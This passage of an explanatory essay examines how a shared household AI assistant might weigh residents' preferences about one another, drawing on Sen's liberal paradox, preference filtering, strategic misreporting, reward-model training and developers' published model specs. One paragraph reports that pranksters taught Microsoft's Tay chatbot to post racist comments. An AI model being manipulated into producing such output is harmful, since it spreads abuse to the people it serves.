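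When several rankings fit the private choices, the outcome can depend on which one the liberal adopts. In the earlier example with four options, Alice decided between p and q, and Bob between r and s. Both preferred s to p and q to r. If Alice withdraws her preference for s over p, the result is p, her second choice. If she withdraws her preference for q over r, the result is r, which she likes least. Either withdrawal is liberal, but Alice has an obvious reason to choose the first.

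One liberal who withdraws a preference can break unanimity, but may not change the outcome when preferences are summed. Suppose Bob's bedtime were still in the sum and 40 neighbours each stood to gain 0.1 units from having his lamp turned off. Their total would be 4 units against Bob's 3, so eleven of them would have to withdraw their disapproval before Bob prevailed. Sen's proposal can therefore supplement protected domains but not replace them.

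### Whether people may trade their rights

The prude and the lewd person could also trade their rights, so that the prude reads the book and the lewd person doesn't. Chang would allow this trade, arguing that a liberal right protects people against unwanted interference and that someone who trades a right away isn't suffering any.

Sen objected that allowing such trades always sacrifices the right and never the Pareto principle, so people's opinions about each other prevail over their choices about their own lives. Chang replies that this happens only when a person's own priorities require it, as the prude's do. Sen also thought that people might refuse such a deal because they believe in minding their own business, even if it would make them happier. Chang agrees that they may refuse, but says that in that case they don't prefer the deal, all things considered. An assistant therefore isn't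 entitled to arrange the swap just because it predicts that both people would be happier. In 1992, Sen accepted that people should generally be able to trade rights of this kind, but he still doubted that they would want to.

Trade would change the dispute about the lamp as well. Alice and Carol could each offer Bob help worth 1.75 units to him, giving up 1.75 units themselves, if he went to bed at eleven. He would gain 3.5 and lose 3, and they would each gain 0.25 overall. The lamp would go off, as under the unfiltered sum, but Alice and Carol would compensate Bob. The 40 neighbours would find such a trade harder to arrange, because each would gain most by letting the others provide the help.

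More generally, Chang would count people's opinions about one another only when a change benefits everyone. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a trivial difference could then change the basis of a decision. The three housemates each valued pastries at 5 but would have had 6 if everyone ate porridge, so under Chang's rule they all get porridge. If Carol valued pastries at 6.01, switching to porridge would leave her 0.01 worse off, so all three would get pastries. Chang replies that there is an important difference between a change that benefits Carol and one that makes her even slightly worse off because of other people's opinions. In practice, Alice and Bob each have a whole unit to gain, so they could easily offer her enough to agree.

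The test should be whether the people making the trade consent, not whether everyone in the house prefers it. If Carol dislikes Bob selling his bedtime to Alice, the deal no longer benefits everybody. But her objection means only that the Pareto principle doesn't require the deal, as Chang says of a similar objector, and it doesn't give her a right to stop it.

### Who enforces the bargain

Sen pointed out that the lewd person can't be sure the prude will actually read the book. With the utilities used earlier, the prude would do best to take the book, leave it closed and claim to have finished it. The lewd person would get 8 by refusing the deal. If he accepted, he would get 10 if the prude read the book and 0 if not, so he should accept only if he thinks the prude is more than 80% likely to read it. According to Chang, Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* showed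 that people who cheat can manipulate Gibbard's scheme.

Chang regards enforcement as a practical problem that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good. An assistant could largely solve this problem, for example by keeping the book and asking the prude about each chapter. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do if the prude wants to stop after chapter three.

An example from McQuillin and Sugden, based on a passage by the economist Friedrich Hayek, shows why the answer matters. A mineowner would rather not hire a certain worker, but would do so to get him to attend her church. The worker would rather not attend, but would do so to get the job. If he can sign away his freedom of worship, he gets the job and goes to church, which both prefer to no deal. If this freedom is *inalienable*, meaning that he can't give it up, and the job can end only if both agree, the owner expects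 him to stop attending as soon as she hires him. She therefore doesn't hire him, and both are worse off. If she could dismiss him at any time, the threat of dismissal might keep him attending, even though he would always be free to stop.

An assistant could likewise arrange the reading in instalments. For each chapter the prude reads, the lewd person leaves the book alone for one evening, and either can stop at any point. Neither then has to trust the other for long, and the assistant never has to force anybody to read. Longer commitments are more dangerous. McQuillin and Sugden also discuss English law in 1869, when John Stuart Mill was writing about marriage. A single woman controlled her own inheritance, but if she married, control passed to her husband, and divorce was very hard to obtain, so she could not easily take back her consent. An assistant could therefore let Bob sell this week's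 bedtimes but not all his future ones.

The mineowner example also shows why the assistant should not buy rights itself. Hayek worried that an employer in a mining town could exercise "an arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over a worker, and an assistant that provides most of the help in a house is in a similar position. If it offered Bob extra shared hours in exchange for an early night, he would have to give up a private choice to get help he might have received anyway. Alice can offer him her own hours without this problem.

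### Where domains run out

All this assumes that we know which choices belong to whom. Gotoh and colleagues compare the colour of a person's shirt with smoking in a shared space. Each person can obviously choose their own shirt, but if no convention settles whether a smoker's wish to smoke takes priority over a non-smoker's wish for clean air, somebody has to decide who has the right. Sen made this point against the procedural approach, arguing that the important question is which moves the rules permit. Farrell admitted that people would always dispute the boundary between private and social decisions politically.

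Gotoh and colleagues propose that people rank outcomes together with the procedures that produce them, and that society then uses those rankings to choose the rules. They work out when this process lets each person decide their own purely private matters. The housemates could use a simpler version to decide whether the living room should be smoke-free. But if they could also vote on who controls Bob's lamp, Alice and Carol would outvote him, so the designer has to assign some private choices to individuals in advance.

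Bob's right to play the drums in his bedroom conflicts with Alice's right to sleep in hers, because the noise carries between rooms. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, argue that, under existing accounts, people would have hardly any rights if they had only those that everyone could exercise together. They conclude that we should base rights on more fundamental values and not expect rights to settle every moral question. An assistant could handle drumming in the sum of preferences instead, where Bob's wish to practice and Alice's wish to sleep both count as personal preferences.

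Children can't just be given the same domain of private choices as adults. A six-year-old would probably make bad choices if she controlled her lamp, and her mother usually wants her to sleep out of concern for her well-being, not to meddle. Letting the mother decide gives her power over somebody else's life, so the assistant must limit what it does on the mother's instructions to protect the child's well-being. The child's domain can grow as she gets older, but the formal theories take people's domains as given and don't cover how fast it should grow.

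Disapproving of someone else's choice can also harm the person who disapproves. Alice may lie awake because she disapproves of Bob's late reading, as the prude might over the book. If this lowers her well-being by 4 units, an assistant using Ng's filter turns the lamp off. An assistant that treats the lamp as part of Bob's protected domain leaves it on, even though Alice loses more than Bob gains.

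Suzumura proposes a compromise in which a person gets their way in a private matter only if that is better for the worst-off person than the alternative. He applies it to the four-option example, supposing that Bob is disabled and worse off than Alice under every option. Alice prefers p to q, which differ only in something private to her, but Bob likes q best and p least, so her right gives way and the rule selects q. Under this rule, how badly off Bob is depends on all his preferences, including those about Alice's private choices, so being worse off gives his meddling more weight. A rule based only on well-being, which let Alice decide when her choice did not affect Bob's well-being, would avoid this.

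### The lamp under four arrangements

Suppose light from Bob's room shines into the corridor, so Alice and Carol may object partly because it affects their sleep. Each would still gain 2 units if the lamp went off at eleven, and Bob would still lose 3.

| What bothers Alice and Carol | Unfiltered sum | Full filter | Bob's domain | Bob's domain, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only disapproval | Off | On | On | Off, and they pay him |
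| Half disapproval, half lost sleep | Off | On | On | Off, and they pay him |
| Only lost sleep | Off | Off | On | Off, and they pay him |

The filter gives the most sensible answers if the assistant knows why people object. But then Alice has a reason to say she can't sleep when she merely disapproves. A domain doesn't depend on her reasons, so she can't gain by misrepresenting them, but it lets Bob keep two people awake for a benefit smaller than the harm to them. Trade can fix that, though it is hard to see why they should have to give him something to let them sleep. Trade also gives Bob a reason to stay up when he is tired, in the hope that they will make him an offer.

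A designer can avoid most of this by splitting the decision, so that Bob alone chooses his bedtime but the light in the corridor still counts in the sum of everyone's preferences. The assistant could then spend half an hour hanging a curtain over the glass above his door. If Alice still objects, she is objecting to something other than lost sleep.

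## Learning which preferences are about other people

Hanging a curtain over Bob's door also tests whether the light or the late reading bothers Alice, because it blocks only the light. Filters depend on distinctions like this, but people's ordinary choices often don't reveal them.

### Two Alices who make the same choices

We can put numbers on Russell's worry about telling a caring but envious person from one who cares only a little. Suppose a first Alice has a caring factor of 0.4 towards Bob and an envy of 0.3, and a second has a caring factor of 0.1 and no envy. Since envy affects both coefficients, their utilities are

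first Alice: 1.3 w_A + 0.1 w_B

second Alice: w_A + 0.1 w_B.

Bob's well-being has the same coefficient for both Alices, but their choices differ slightly because choices depend on the ratio of the coefficient on Alice's own well-being to the one on Bob's. The first Alice gives up a unit of her own well-being only if Bob gains more than 13 units, and the second only if he gains more than 10.

But if the first Alice's caring factor is 0.43, her utility is 1.3 w_A + 0.13 w_B, which is exactly 1.3 times the second's. Rescaling a utility doesn't change choices, so an assistant could watch the two forever without finding a difference. In general, a caring factor c with an envy of E produces the same choices as a caring factor k without envy whenever

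(c − E) / (1 + E) = k.

A filter that removes envy would treat these two cases differently. If Carol has no feelings about Bob, he gets 41.7 of the 100 hours when Alice's caring factor is 0.43 and 35.5 hours when it is 0.1.

To tell them apart, we need to see Alice in more situations or assume more about her. Suppose her envy stops once she has caught up with Bob. When she is behind him, both Alices want him to gain more than 10 for each unit they give up. When she is ahead, the second still wants 10, but the first wants only 2.3. This test fails if the first Alice is also proud. With a pride of 0.3, she wants 10 when she is ahead too. Two exchange rates can't determine three unknowns (caring, envy and pride), so the assistant has to make an assumption about one of them.

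The assistant could also vary whether Alice can see Bob's gain, since people mostly envy possessions and status. Suppose a new bicycle and a week of undisturbed sleep are worth the same to Bob. If Alice is happy to help him sleep but not to help him get the bicycle, envy is a likely explanation, though she may instead care more about his health than his transport.

People's emotions are also evidence of their preferences about others. In one of Russell's examples, a frustrated Harriet slaps a ten-year-old. Her robot should usually attribute this to anger and a lack of self-control, not to sadism. In another, Harriet shouts angrily at a child for not doing her homework. The robot could learn from this how much Harriet wants the child to do well, but it might conclude the opposite if it ignored the reason for her anger.

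### Measuring social preferences

Psychologists measure *social value orientation* (SVO) by asking people to choose between ways of dividing points or money between themselves and someone else. Stanley and colleagues describe the result as an arrow on a graph whose axes are the person's own payoff and the other person's payoff. The arrow's direction shows how much the person will sacrifice for someone else, and its length shows how consistent their choices are. Early researchers sorted people into types such as prosocial, individualistic and competitive. The SVO Slider, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in 2011, gives a continuous score instead.

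On such a graph, a caring factor of 0.5 is an arrow about 27 degrees above the axis for one's own payoff, and Carol's −0.8 is an arrow about 39 degrees below it. The two Alices who make the same choices have the same arrow, because a single angle can't separate caring from envy. Results for strangers are also weak evidence of how much someone cares about a particular housemate. Since each person has a separate caring factor for each of the others, three people have six factors between them, and 41 residents have 1,640.

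*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses ordinary behaviour instead of special tasks. The algorithm looks for a reward function that would make a person's actions sensible. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues study, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and people are more likely to choose actions with higher rewards but sometimes make mistakes. The algorithm finds the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely.

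To estimate Alice's caring factor, we could include both her own well-being and Bob's among the features, then divide the weight on his well-being by the weight on hers. This works only if the two vary separately. If Alice always cooks for both of them, we can't infer whom she is cooking for. The method also needs a good model of mistakes. Russell points out that when the Go champion Lee Sedol played a move that guaranteed his defeat by the program AlphaGo, it would have been wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. Similarly, Alice may forget Bob's birthday without wishing him ill.

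Stanley and colleagues, who compared 476 utility functions (526 in the latest version), tried to separate more motives. In an ordinary dictator game, the total is fixed, so giving away a dollar also reduces the gap between the players by two dollars, and generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues instead drew all the payoffs at random. For example, a student who would get 2 either way might have to choose whether another student got 3 or 5. An altruistic student would choose 5, while an envious one would choose 3.

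They assumed that a student chooses option A over option B with probability

e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ)),

where τ measures how random the student's choices are. For each utility function, a computer searched for the parameters that made the recorded responses most likely. Functions with more parameters almost always fit better, so the scoring rule penalised each extra parameter. Across 6,880 responses, the penalty was about 8.8 points per parameter. Removing altruism from the best function made its score about 442 points worse, so the term was easily worth including.

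It is harder to know what the fitted altruism means. Let x be a student's own payoff and y the other student's. A simple function with self-interest s, altruism a, envy e and guilt g is

U = s x + a y − e max(y − x, 0) − g max(x − y, 0).

Adding 0.2 to s and g and subtracting 0.2 from a and e leaves U unchanged for every pair of payoffs. A student with an altruism of 0.1 could therefore equally have an altruism of −0.1. The best function avoids this only because it raises the terms to different powers, so whether a student counts as kind or spiteful can depend on the exact shape of the curves.

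The published estimates vary a lot. In another version of their paper, Stanley and colleagues put the share of students with negative altruism at about 51% instead of 27%, and the ratio of self-interest to altruism at about nine instead of three. The ratio of nine is an average over only 30 students because it excludes those with negative parameters.

Stanley and colleagues also tested their model of learning on simulated players whose altruism they knew. One program made 25 choices while another observed and updated its beliefs. Observers that started out very unsure reached estimates that correlated with the truth at between 0.79 and 0.91. Observers that started out confident barely learned, and across all pairs the correlation was only about 0.3 near the end. An assistant should therefore start out very unsure about Carol's altruism. The test was an easy case, though, because the simulated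 players had no envy or guilt built in.

Asking the housemates about each other may not help much. The students' predictions of one another's choices implied that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but their actual choices implied the reverse.

An assistant that can hold a conversation can ask Alice why she wants something. Her answer could distinguish between motives that no choice of hers would tell apart, provided she knows her motives and has no reason to hide them.

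### Why Alice hides her affection

Suppose Carol has no feelings about Bob, and Alice's caring factor towards him is again 0.5. The assistant asks each person how much they care about the others, believes the answers and maximises the unfiltered sum with equal weights.

| Alice's report | Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Carol's hours | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 28.6 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 5.23 |
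| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 5.26 |

Alice's utility in the last column includes her real affection for Bob, and she still does better by hiding it. She wants his well-being to count half as much as hers. The assistant already counts it equally, because Bob's own utility is in the sum. When she reports her affection, his well-being counts one and a half times as much as hers, which moves the division further from what she wants.

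She could go further and claim to dislike him, but Carol would then get half of whatever he lost. If we start from an even split and take an hour from Bob, Alice gets half an hour, and her gain is exactly cancelled by her concern for his loss. A report of zero is therefore the best she can do when her factor is 0.5. More generally, if n people have equal weights, only Alice has feelings about anyone, and her true factor towards Bob is c, her most profitable report about him is

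(n − 1)c − 1,

or −1 if that is higher. For three people, this gives the following results.

| Alice's true factor | Bob's hours if she is honest | Her best report | Bob's hours after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 39.4 | −0.4 | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.9 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 66.7 |

The first row is the most worrying. If Alice is merely selfish, she gains by pretending to hate Bob, because the assistant then gives all his hours to her and Carol. A hostility filter prevents this by treating any negative report as zero.

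In the last row, she exaggerates her love because half of what Bob receives comes out of Carol's share. In a group of ten, the loss is spread over nine people, so an Alice with a true factor of 0.5 should claim a factor of 3.5. If everyone instead has the same total stake, the weight Alice gives Bob comes entirely out of her own. An honest report then leaves her with 22.2 hours and a utility of 5.00, so she has even more reason to hide her affection.

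Economists have a remedy called the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, which Fickinger and colleagues mention but do not use. It charges each person for the effect they have on everyone else. If Alice were absent, Bob and Carol would have 50 hours each and a total utility of 7.82. With her present, their total is 7.11 if she is honest and 7.01 if she hides her affection, so her fee is 0.71 or 0.81. Honesty lowers her utility by 0.03 but reduces her fee by 0.10. The mechanism works if money is worth the same to everyone and nobody cares what the others pay. If Alice also cares about Bob's bank balance, his fee affects her utility and the calculation fails.

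The full filter removes the problem without payments. Since it ignores all caring factors, Alice has no reason to lie about hers.

### Carol's visitors and the need for quiet

But a filter still gives people an incentive to make an external preference sound personal. Alice, for example, might claim that Bob's lamp keeps her awake. Suppose the assistant manages the living-room calendar, and Carol's friends visit every Friday, which is worth 4 units to her. Bob disapproves of them and would gain 5 units if they stayed away, although he wears headphones on Fridays and never hears them.

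| What Bob says | Unfiltered sum | Full filter |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't like her friends" | No visitors | Visitors |
| "I need quiet on Fridays" | No visitors | No visitors |

A filter gives Bob a reason to lie that he wouldn't otherwise have, because honesty gets him nothing and claiming to need quiet gets him 5. Charging him 4 for his effect on Carol doesn't stop this, because he still gains 1. Such fees encourage people to be honest when the assistant maximises everything they want, but a filter is designed to ignore some of what they want.

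The assistant can look for a solution that meets the stated need but not the hidden wish. It could book Bob a quiet room at the library or ask Carol's friends to play chess. It could also check whether he objects when Alice's choir practises just as loudly. If he turns down the library and doesn't mind the choir, he probably objects to the visitors rather than the noise.

But someone who really needs quiet may have a good reason to refuse the library, such as a bad knee, and an assistant that expects deceit would treat them unfairly. Bob can also learn which answers work. It is better to make the rule as general as the reason he gives. If he says he needs quiet on Fridays, Friday becomes a quiet evening for everyone, and he can't play his drums. If drumming on Fridays is worth 6 to him, he would rather put up with the visitors.

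This doesn't detect every disguised preference. If Bob never drums on Fridays, he gives up nothing under the rule. He may also believe his own complaint, since people find noise more annoying when they dislike the person making it.

### Making dishonesty costly

The general rule works because Bob has to live with the consequences of what he claims to want. Fickinger and colleagues use the same idea in their model of a robot that learns from several users' demonstrations.

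A 1978 version of Gibbard's theorem shows that using chance does little to prevent strategic behavior. Even with chance, essentially the only procedures that leave no room for strategy are random mixtures of ones with just two possible outcomes and ones that let a single person choose.

Cheating can also be easy. One common way to learn from several people is to pool their demonstrations and make the robot's behaviour match the average. Suppose Alice spends 20% of her demonstration cleaning windows and Carol would like the robot to spend 60% of its time on them. If Carol demonstrates 60%, the robot will spend 40%. To get what she wants, she calculates

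2 × 60 − 20 = 100

and does nothing but clean windows. Fickinger and colleagues prove that for this kind of learning, a person who knows the others' demonstrations can compute the most profitable one in *polynomial time*, which roughly means that the calculation stays manageable as the problem grows. We therefore can't rely on the difficulty of cheating to keep people honest.

Whether a person gains by misleading the assistant about their preferences depends on who else it serves. In a small simulated world, Fickinger and colleagues paired one person with each of two partners. An honest demonstration was best when the partner shared one of the person's tastes, but a misleading one was better when the partner shared none.

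Their solution, collegiality, works by making the demonstration itself matter. Suppose people care β times as much about the reward from their own work as about the reward from what the robot does later. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, a misleading demonstration costs at least β and can gain at most M. Honesty is therefore best whenever β is greater than M, however the robot uses the demonstrations. (The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step. For a task with several steps, the argument needs the largest total reward.)

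Smaller values of β also reduce the incentive to vote strategically. Suppose three people vote on three options, each person's utilities add up to 1, and the robot breaks ties at random. If the other two voters split between Carol's second and third choices, a vote for her favourite produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. A vote for her second choice makes it win, so she gains by switching if it is worth more than 1/3. If each voter also receives the option they vote for, with β = 1, she gains by switching only if twice the value of her second choice is more than the value of her favourite plus 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this reduces the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote strategically from one third to one ninth.

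In the simulated world, however, β had to be about 100 before the strategic person became honest. This is a serious limitation for a household assistant, because people want it to do most of the work, and the less they do themselves, the less they lose by giving a misleading demonstration.

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where racist comments would have had consequences for whoever wrote them. But people also hide sincere opinions from their employers, so facing consequences for what they write doesn't always make them honest.

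Honest demonstrations may still reveal too little. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Alice, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Bob. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that rewards people for each option only the first time they choose it. People then work through the options in order of preference, and the robot is more likely to pick options that they chose early. With m options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(m log m) times the robot's average total. However, a ranking can only narrow down a caring factor, because the factor is a ratio of strengths and a ranking gives only an order.

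None of this is specifically about preferences over other users. Rewards in the model can depend on anything in the robot's world, so Carol's reward could be higher when Bob's laundry is undone. But the demonstrations might not reveal this, because Carol cleans the windows the same way whether or not she resents Bob. To measure her resentment, the assistant would have to let her use her own time to make him worse off.

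Affection is easier to measure. Suppose Alice has 60 hours of help, Bob has 20, and she can give him any of hers. With a caring factor of 0.5, she gives him 6.7 hours, which leaves her with 53.3 and him with 26.7. His hours divided by hers equal her caring factor. She has no reason to give more or less than she wants to, as long as the assistant doesn't use her gift to decide how to divide the next 100 hours.

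## What designers of shared AI systems propose and do

Letting Alice give away her hours shows the assistant how much she cares about Bob, but someone still has to decide how it should use that information. Researchers have made several proposals, while companies that run AI systems for millions of people have mostly avoided the question by telling their models whose instructions to follow.

### Proposals from researchers

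Russell would keep adding up people's preferences but cautiously remove malice from the sum, following Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. This is the hostility filter in the household example. The best reason for it comes from the group of six, where mild dislike can't add up to a reason to harm someone if no caring factor can be negative, because then no effective weight can be negative.

To apply Russell's exclusion, though, the assistant has to recognise malice, which people can disguise or mistake for a grievance. The exclusion also doesn't prevent meddling. Alice and Carol wanted Bob's lamp off because they disapproved of late nights, not because they wished him ill, so their preferences would still count and the lamp would stay off.

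Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, suggested idealising people's wishes instead of sorting them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these idealised wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. He also wanted people's wishes to stop the AI from doing something more easily than they could make it act.

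Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the part of Carol's resentment that rests on her false belief about the bicycle would disappear once she knew more. Bob, equally well informed, would strongly oppose any malice that remained, so the AI would probably not act on it. The proposal is attractive because programmers don't have to write a list of bad preferences, which would make their own moral mistakes permanent.

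But Yudkowsky gave no formula for coherence, so we can't work out how strongly the sixth person would have to object to stop the other five. Unanimous meddling would pass easily, because the three housemates' wishes would cohere if they still wanted one another to eat porridge after learning everything about it. Yudkowsky was also writing about an AI that might reshape the world, where holding back is often safer. The household's assistant has to divide 100 hours even if nobody agrees, since doing nothing would leave everyone's laundry undone.

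Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would stop summing people's preferences altogether. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A preference about somebody else then has no weight of its own. Carol can bring up her resentment of Bob in the negotiation, but her wish for him to do badly is unlikely to persuade him to accept a rule.

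The strongest argument for aligning AI with norms instead of preferences is that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Norms can also preserve differences that an average would hide. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where nurses learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences could lose both points of view, although the two professions share principles such as respect for patients' autonomy.

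Negotiation moves the problem to the stage where people choose the rules. A prejudiced majority could agree on a norm that excludes the minority, and if every person has a veto, Carol can hold out for a rule that hurts Bob. Li points out that participation also puts the burden of working out and communicating values on the affected groups. Groups with poorer institutions for doing this may end up with worse norms. In a household, however, the negotiation could be short. The three housemates might agree on equal shares that anyone can give away, and the assistant would then not have to measure anybody's utility.

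### Rating answers that other people will receive

Chatbot developers already combine many people's preferences when they train on human feedback. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually aren't the ones who will receive them, so their ratings can include opinions about what others should read. Mishra applied Sen's theorem to this kind of training.

Suppose a user asks a shared assistant how to read until two in the morning without waking anyone, and raters compare two answers. One recommends a clip-on lamp, and the other tells him to go to sleep. Of 100 raters, 40 read late themselves and prefer the first answer. The other 60 never read late, but think adults should be in bed by eleven.

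As Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, explain, developers commonly train a reward model r by assuming that a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

If each rater compares the two answers once, the best fit makes this probability equal to the share of raters who chose x. The reward for telling him to go to sleep therefore exceeds the reward for the lamp by log(60/40), or about 0.41. This number depends only on how many raters chose each answer. If the lamp answer were worth 3 units to each late reader and the other answer 0.1 to each disapproving rater, an unfiltered sum would favour the lamp by 120 to 6. The reward model would still favour telling him to go to sleep, because a majority chose that answer, however mild their disapproval.

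The next stage of training can exaggerate that majority. The developer adjusts the chatbot to earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty of β times a measure of how far it has moved from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot gave both answers equally often before, the best policy has odds of

(60/40)^(1/β)

in favour of telling the user to sleep. When β is 1, he gets that answer 60% of the time. When β is 0.1, he gets it about 98% of the time.

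In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects ratings but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. They showed that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each answer by how often it would be preferred to a randomly chosen alternative.

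In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less, which badly hurts the few who need it. The well-off students may have no opinion about what poorer students should read, but when everyone's ratings are pooled, their preferences about their own answers also change the answers poorer students get.

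The paper's remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people may disagree. This method would flag the bedtime question, but it wouldn't show which raters were judging on their own behalf.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) address disagreement about offensive text with a model that predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. A developer can then consider the targeted group's views, even if its members are a small minority of the raters.

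A simpler filter would be to ask raters which answer they would want if they had asked the question themselves. This works well for questions about bedtimes but badly for a question about how to poison a neighbour. The person asking wants a useful answer, so the filter would discard raters' objections, even though these protect the neighbour's personal preference not to be poisoned. The filter therefore has to keep objections based on harm and remove those based only on disapproval, as Mill would have done.

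Some ratings may not express the rater's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise developers for confusing judgements about a particular norm with what people prefer all things considered. A rater who follows written instructions to choose the less harmful answer is applying someone else's standard, and may prefer the other answer. If the instructions are moralistic, the meddling in the ratings comes from whoever wrote them rather than from the raters.

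Habib and colleagues argue that no single policy can satisfy groups whose moral judgements conflict. They imagine N groups, each of which gives its favourite answer an approval of 1 and every other group's favourite a low approval of ε. If the chatbot chooses among the favourites equally often, each group's average approval is

ε + (1 − ε)/N.

With ε = 0.1 and four groups, this is 0.325, so if every group requires at least 0.4, the chatbot satisfies none of them. But as with Mishra's raters, giving each group its own answer would satisfy everyone, unless the groups also objected to what the others received.

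Habib and colleagues also claim that universal agreement is impossible whenever groups disagree about some action in a given situation. Their stated assumptions don't imply this, because two groups can disagree about one answer and both accept another. Agreement is impossible only if no useful answer is acceptable to everyone.

### Developers' rules about other people

No deployed assistant appears to maximise an explicit weighted sum of its users' utilities, judging by what developers have published. The main public documents instead rank instructions and restrict harm.

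OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them, in order, are OpenAI's system-level instructions, instructions from an application's developer, instructions from its users, and default guidelines. The root rules mostly forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and its models should not pursue it independently.

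Users in a shared chat all have the same level of authority. Under OpenAI's rule, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two contradict each other. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but when everybody writes as "the user", it could let whoever speaks last decide. If Alice asks for a quiet Friday and Carol then asks the assistant to invite her friends, a literal reading of the rule favours Carol, although a sensible model would check with the others first.

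The developer of a household application could avoid this by writing a higher-level instruction that only Bob may control Bob's lamp. This would create a protected domain, and the developer, rather than the housemates, would decide where each domain ends.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists its five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an order of command in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the work within both. The blogger thezvi compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

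One revision could affect people outside the conversation. Controlling side effects used to be a root rule but is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Carol could tell the model to ignore how her plans affect Bob's evening, though the rules against serious harm would still apply. The change may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise many side effects.

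Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's *principals* (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users) from everyone else. Claude acts for its principals but should still care about other people's interests. For example, when it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. This is like giving the elderly neighbour some weight whether or not the users like her, except that the constitution doesn't specify how much.

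When several people share Claude, Anthropic allows a business to divide authority among them by subject, so that one person might decide a project's design and another how to allocate its resources. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the benefits of a request against how likely and how severe any harm would be, and to consider whether the person at risk has consented. Claude is meant to weigh people's interests by judgement, without a formula. thezvi contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's reliance on rules.

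These rules against harm and a filter prevent different things. Suppose Carol asks the assistant to put bleach in Bob's wash. A rule against damaging his property blocks this, whatever her motive. If she instead asks it to clean windows all evening so that it never gets to his laundry, the rule doesn't apply, because cleaning windows is harmless. A filter on an explicit sum would remove her wish to see his laundry undone, and the assistant would weigh clean windows against clean shirts. But with only the filter, the assistant might still ruin one of Bob's shirts if this saved Alice and Carol enough time.

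### Asking the public

When a company asks the public how its chatbot should behave, it invites people to express preferences about other people's conversations. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it decided which changes to adopt in response to the disagreements. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several of these changes in September 2025, in the sections on staying within bounds and seeking the truth.

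In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Moderators removed hateful statements, a simple form of input filtering. Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements that did well in both.

The score they used multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants, and 90% of that group supports a statement about the smaller group, but only 20% of the smaller group agrees. A second statement has 60% support in each group. The first statement has more support overall (76% against 60%), but the second scores higher (0.36 against 0.18).

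| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall support | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the smaller group | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Acceptable to both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

An ordinary vote would rank the first statement higher, but the product reverses the order. This protects a minority against a hostile majority without anyone identifying the hostility. It works only if the minority is large enough, and votes differently enough, for the software to detect it as a group, so it would probably not protect one person outvoted by the other five in an office of six.

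### Group chats and tests with several users

Designers of assistants for group chats have focused on how the assistant takes part in the conversation. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said ChatGPT would follow the conversation, decide when to reply, and not use anyone's personal memory in the group. This approach largely leaves members to settle their own disputes.

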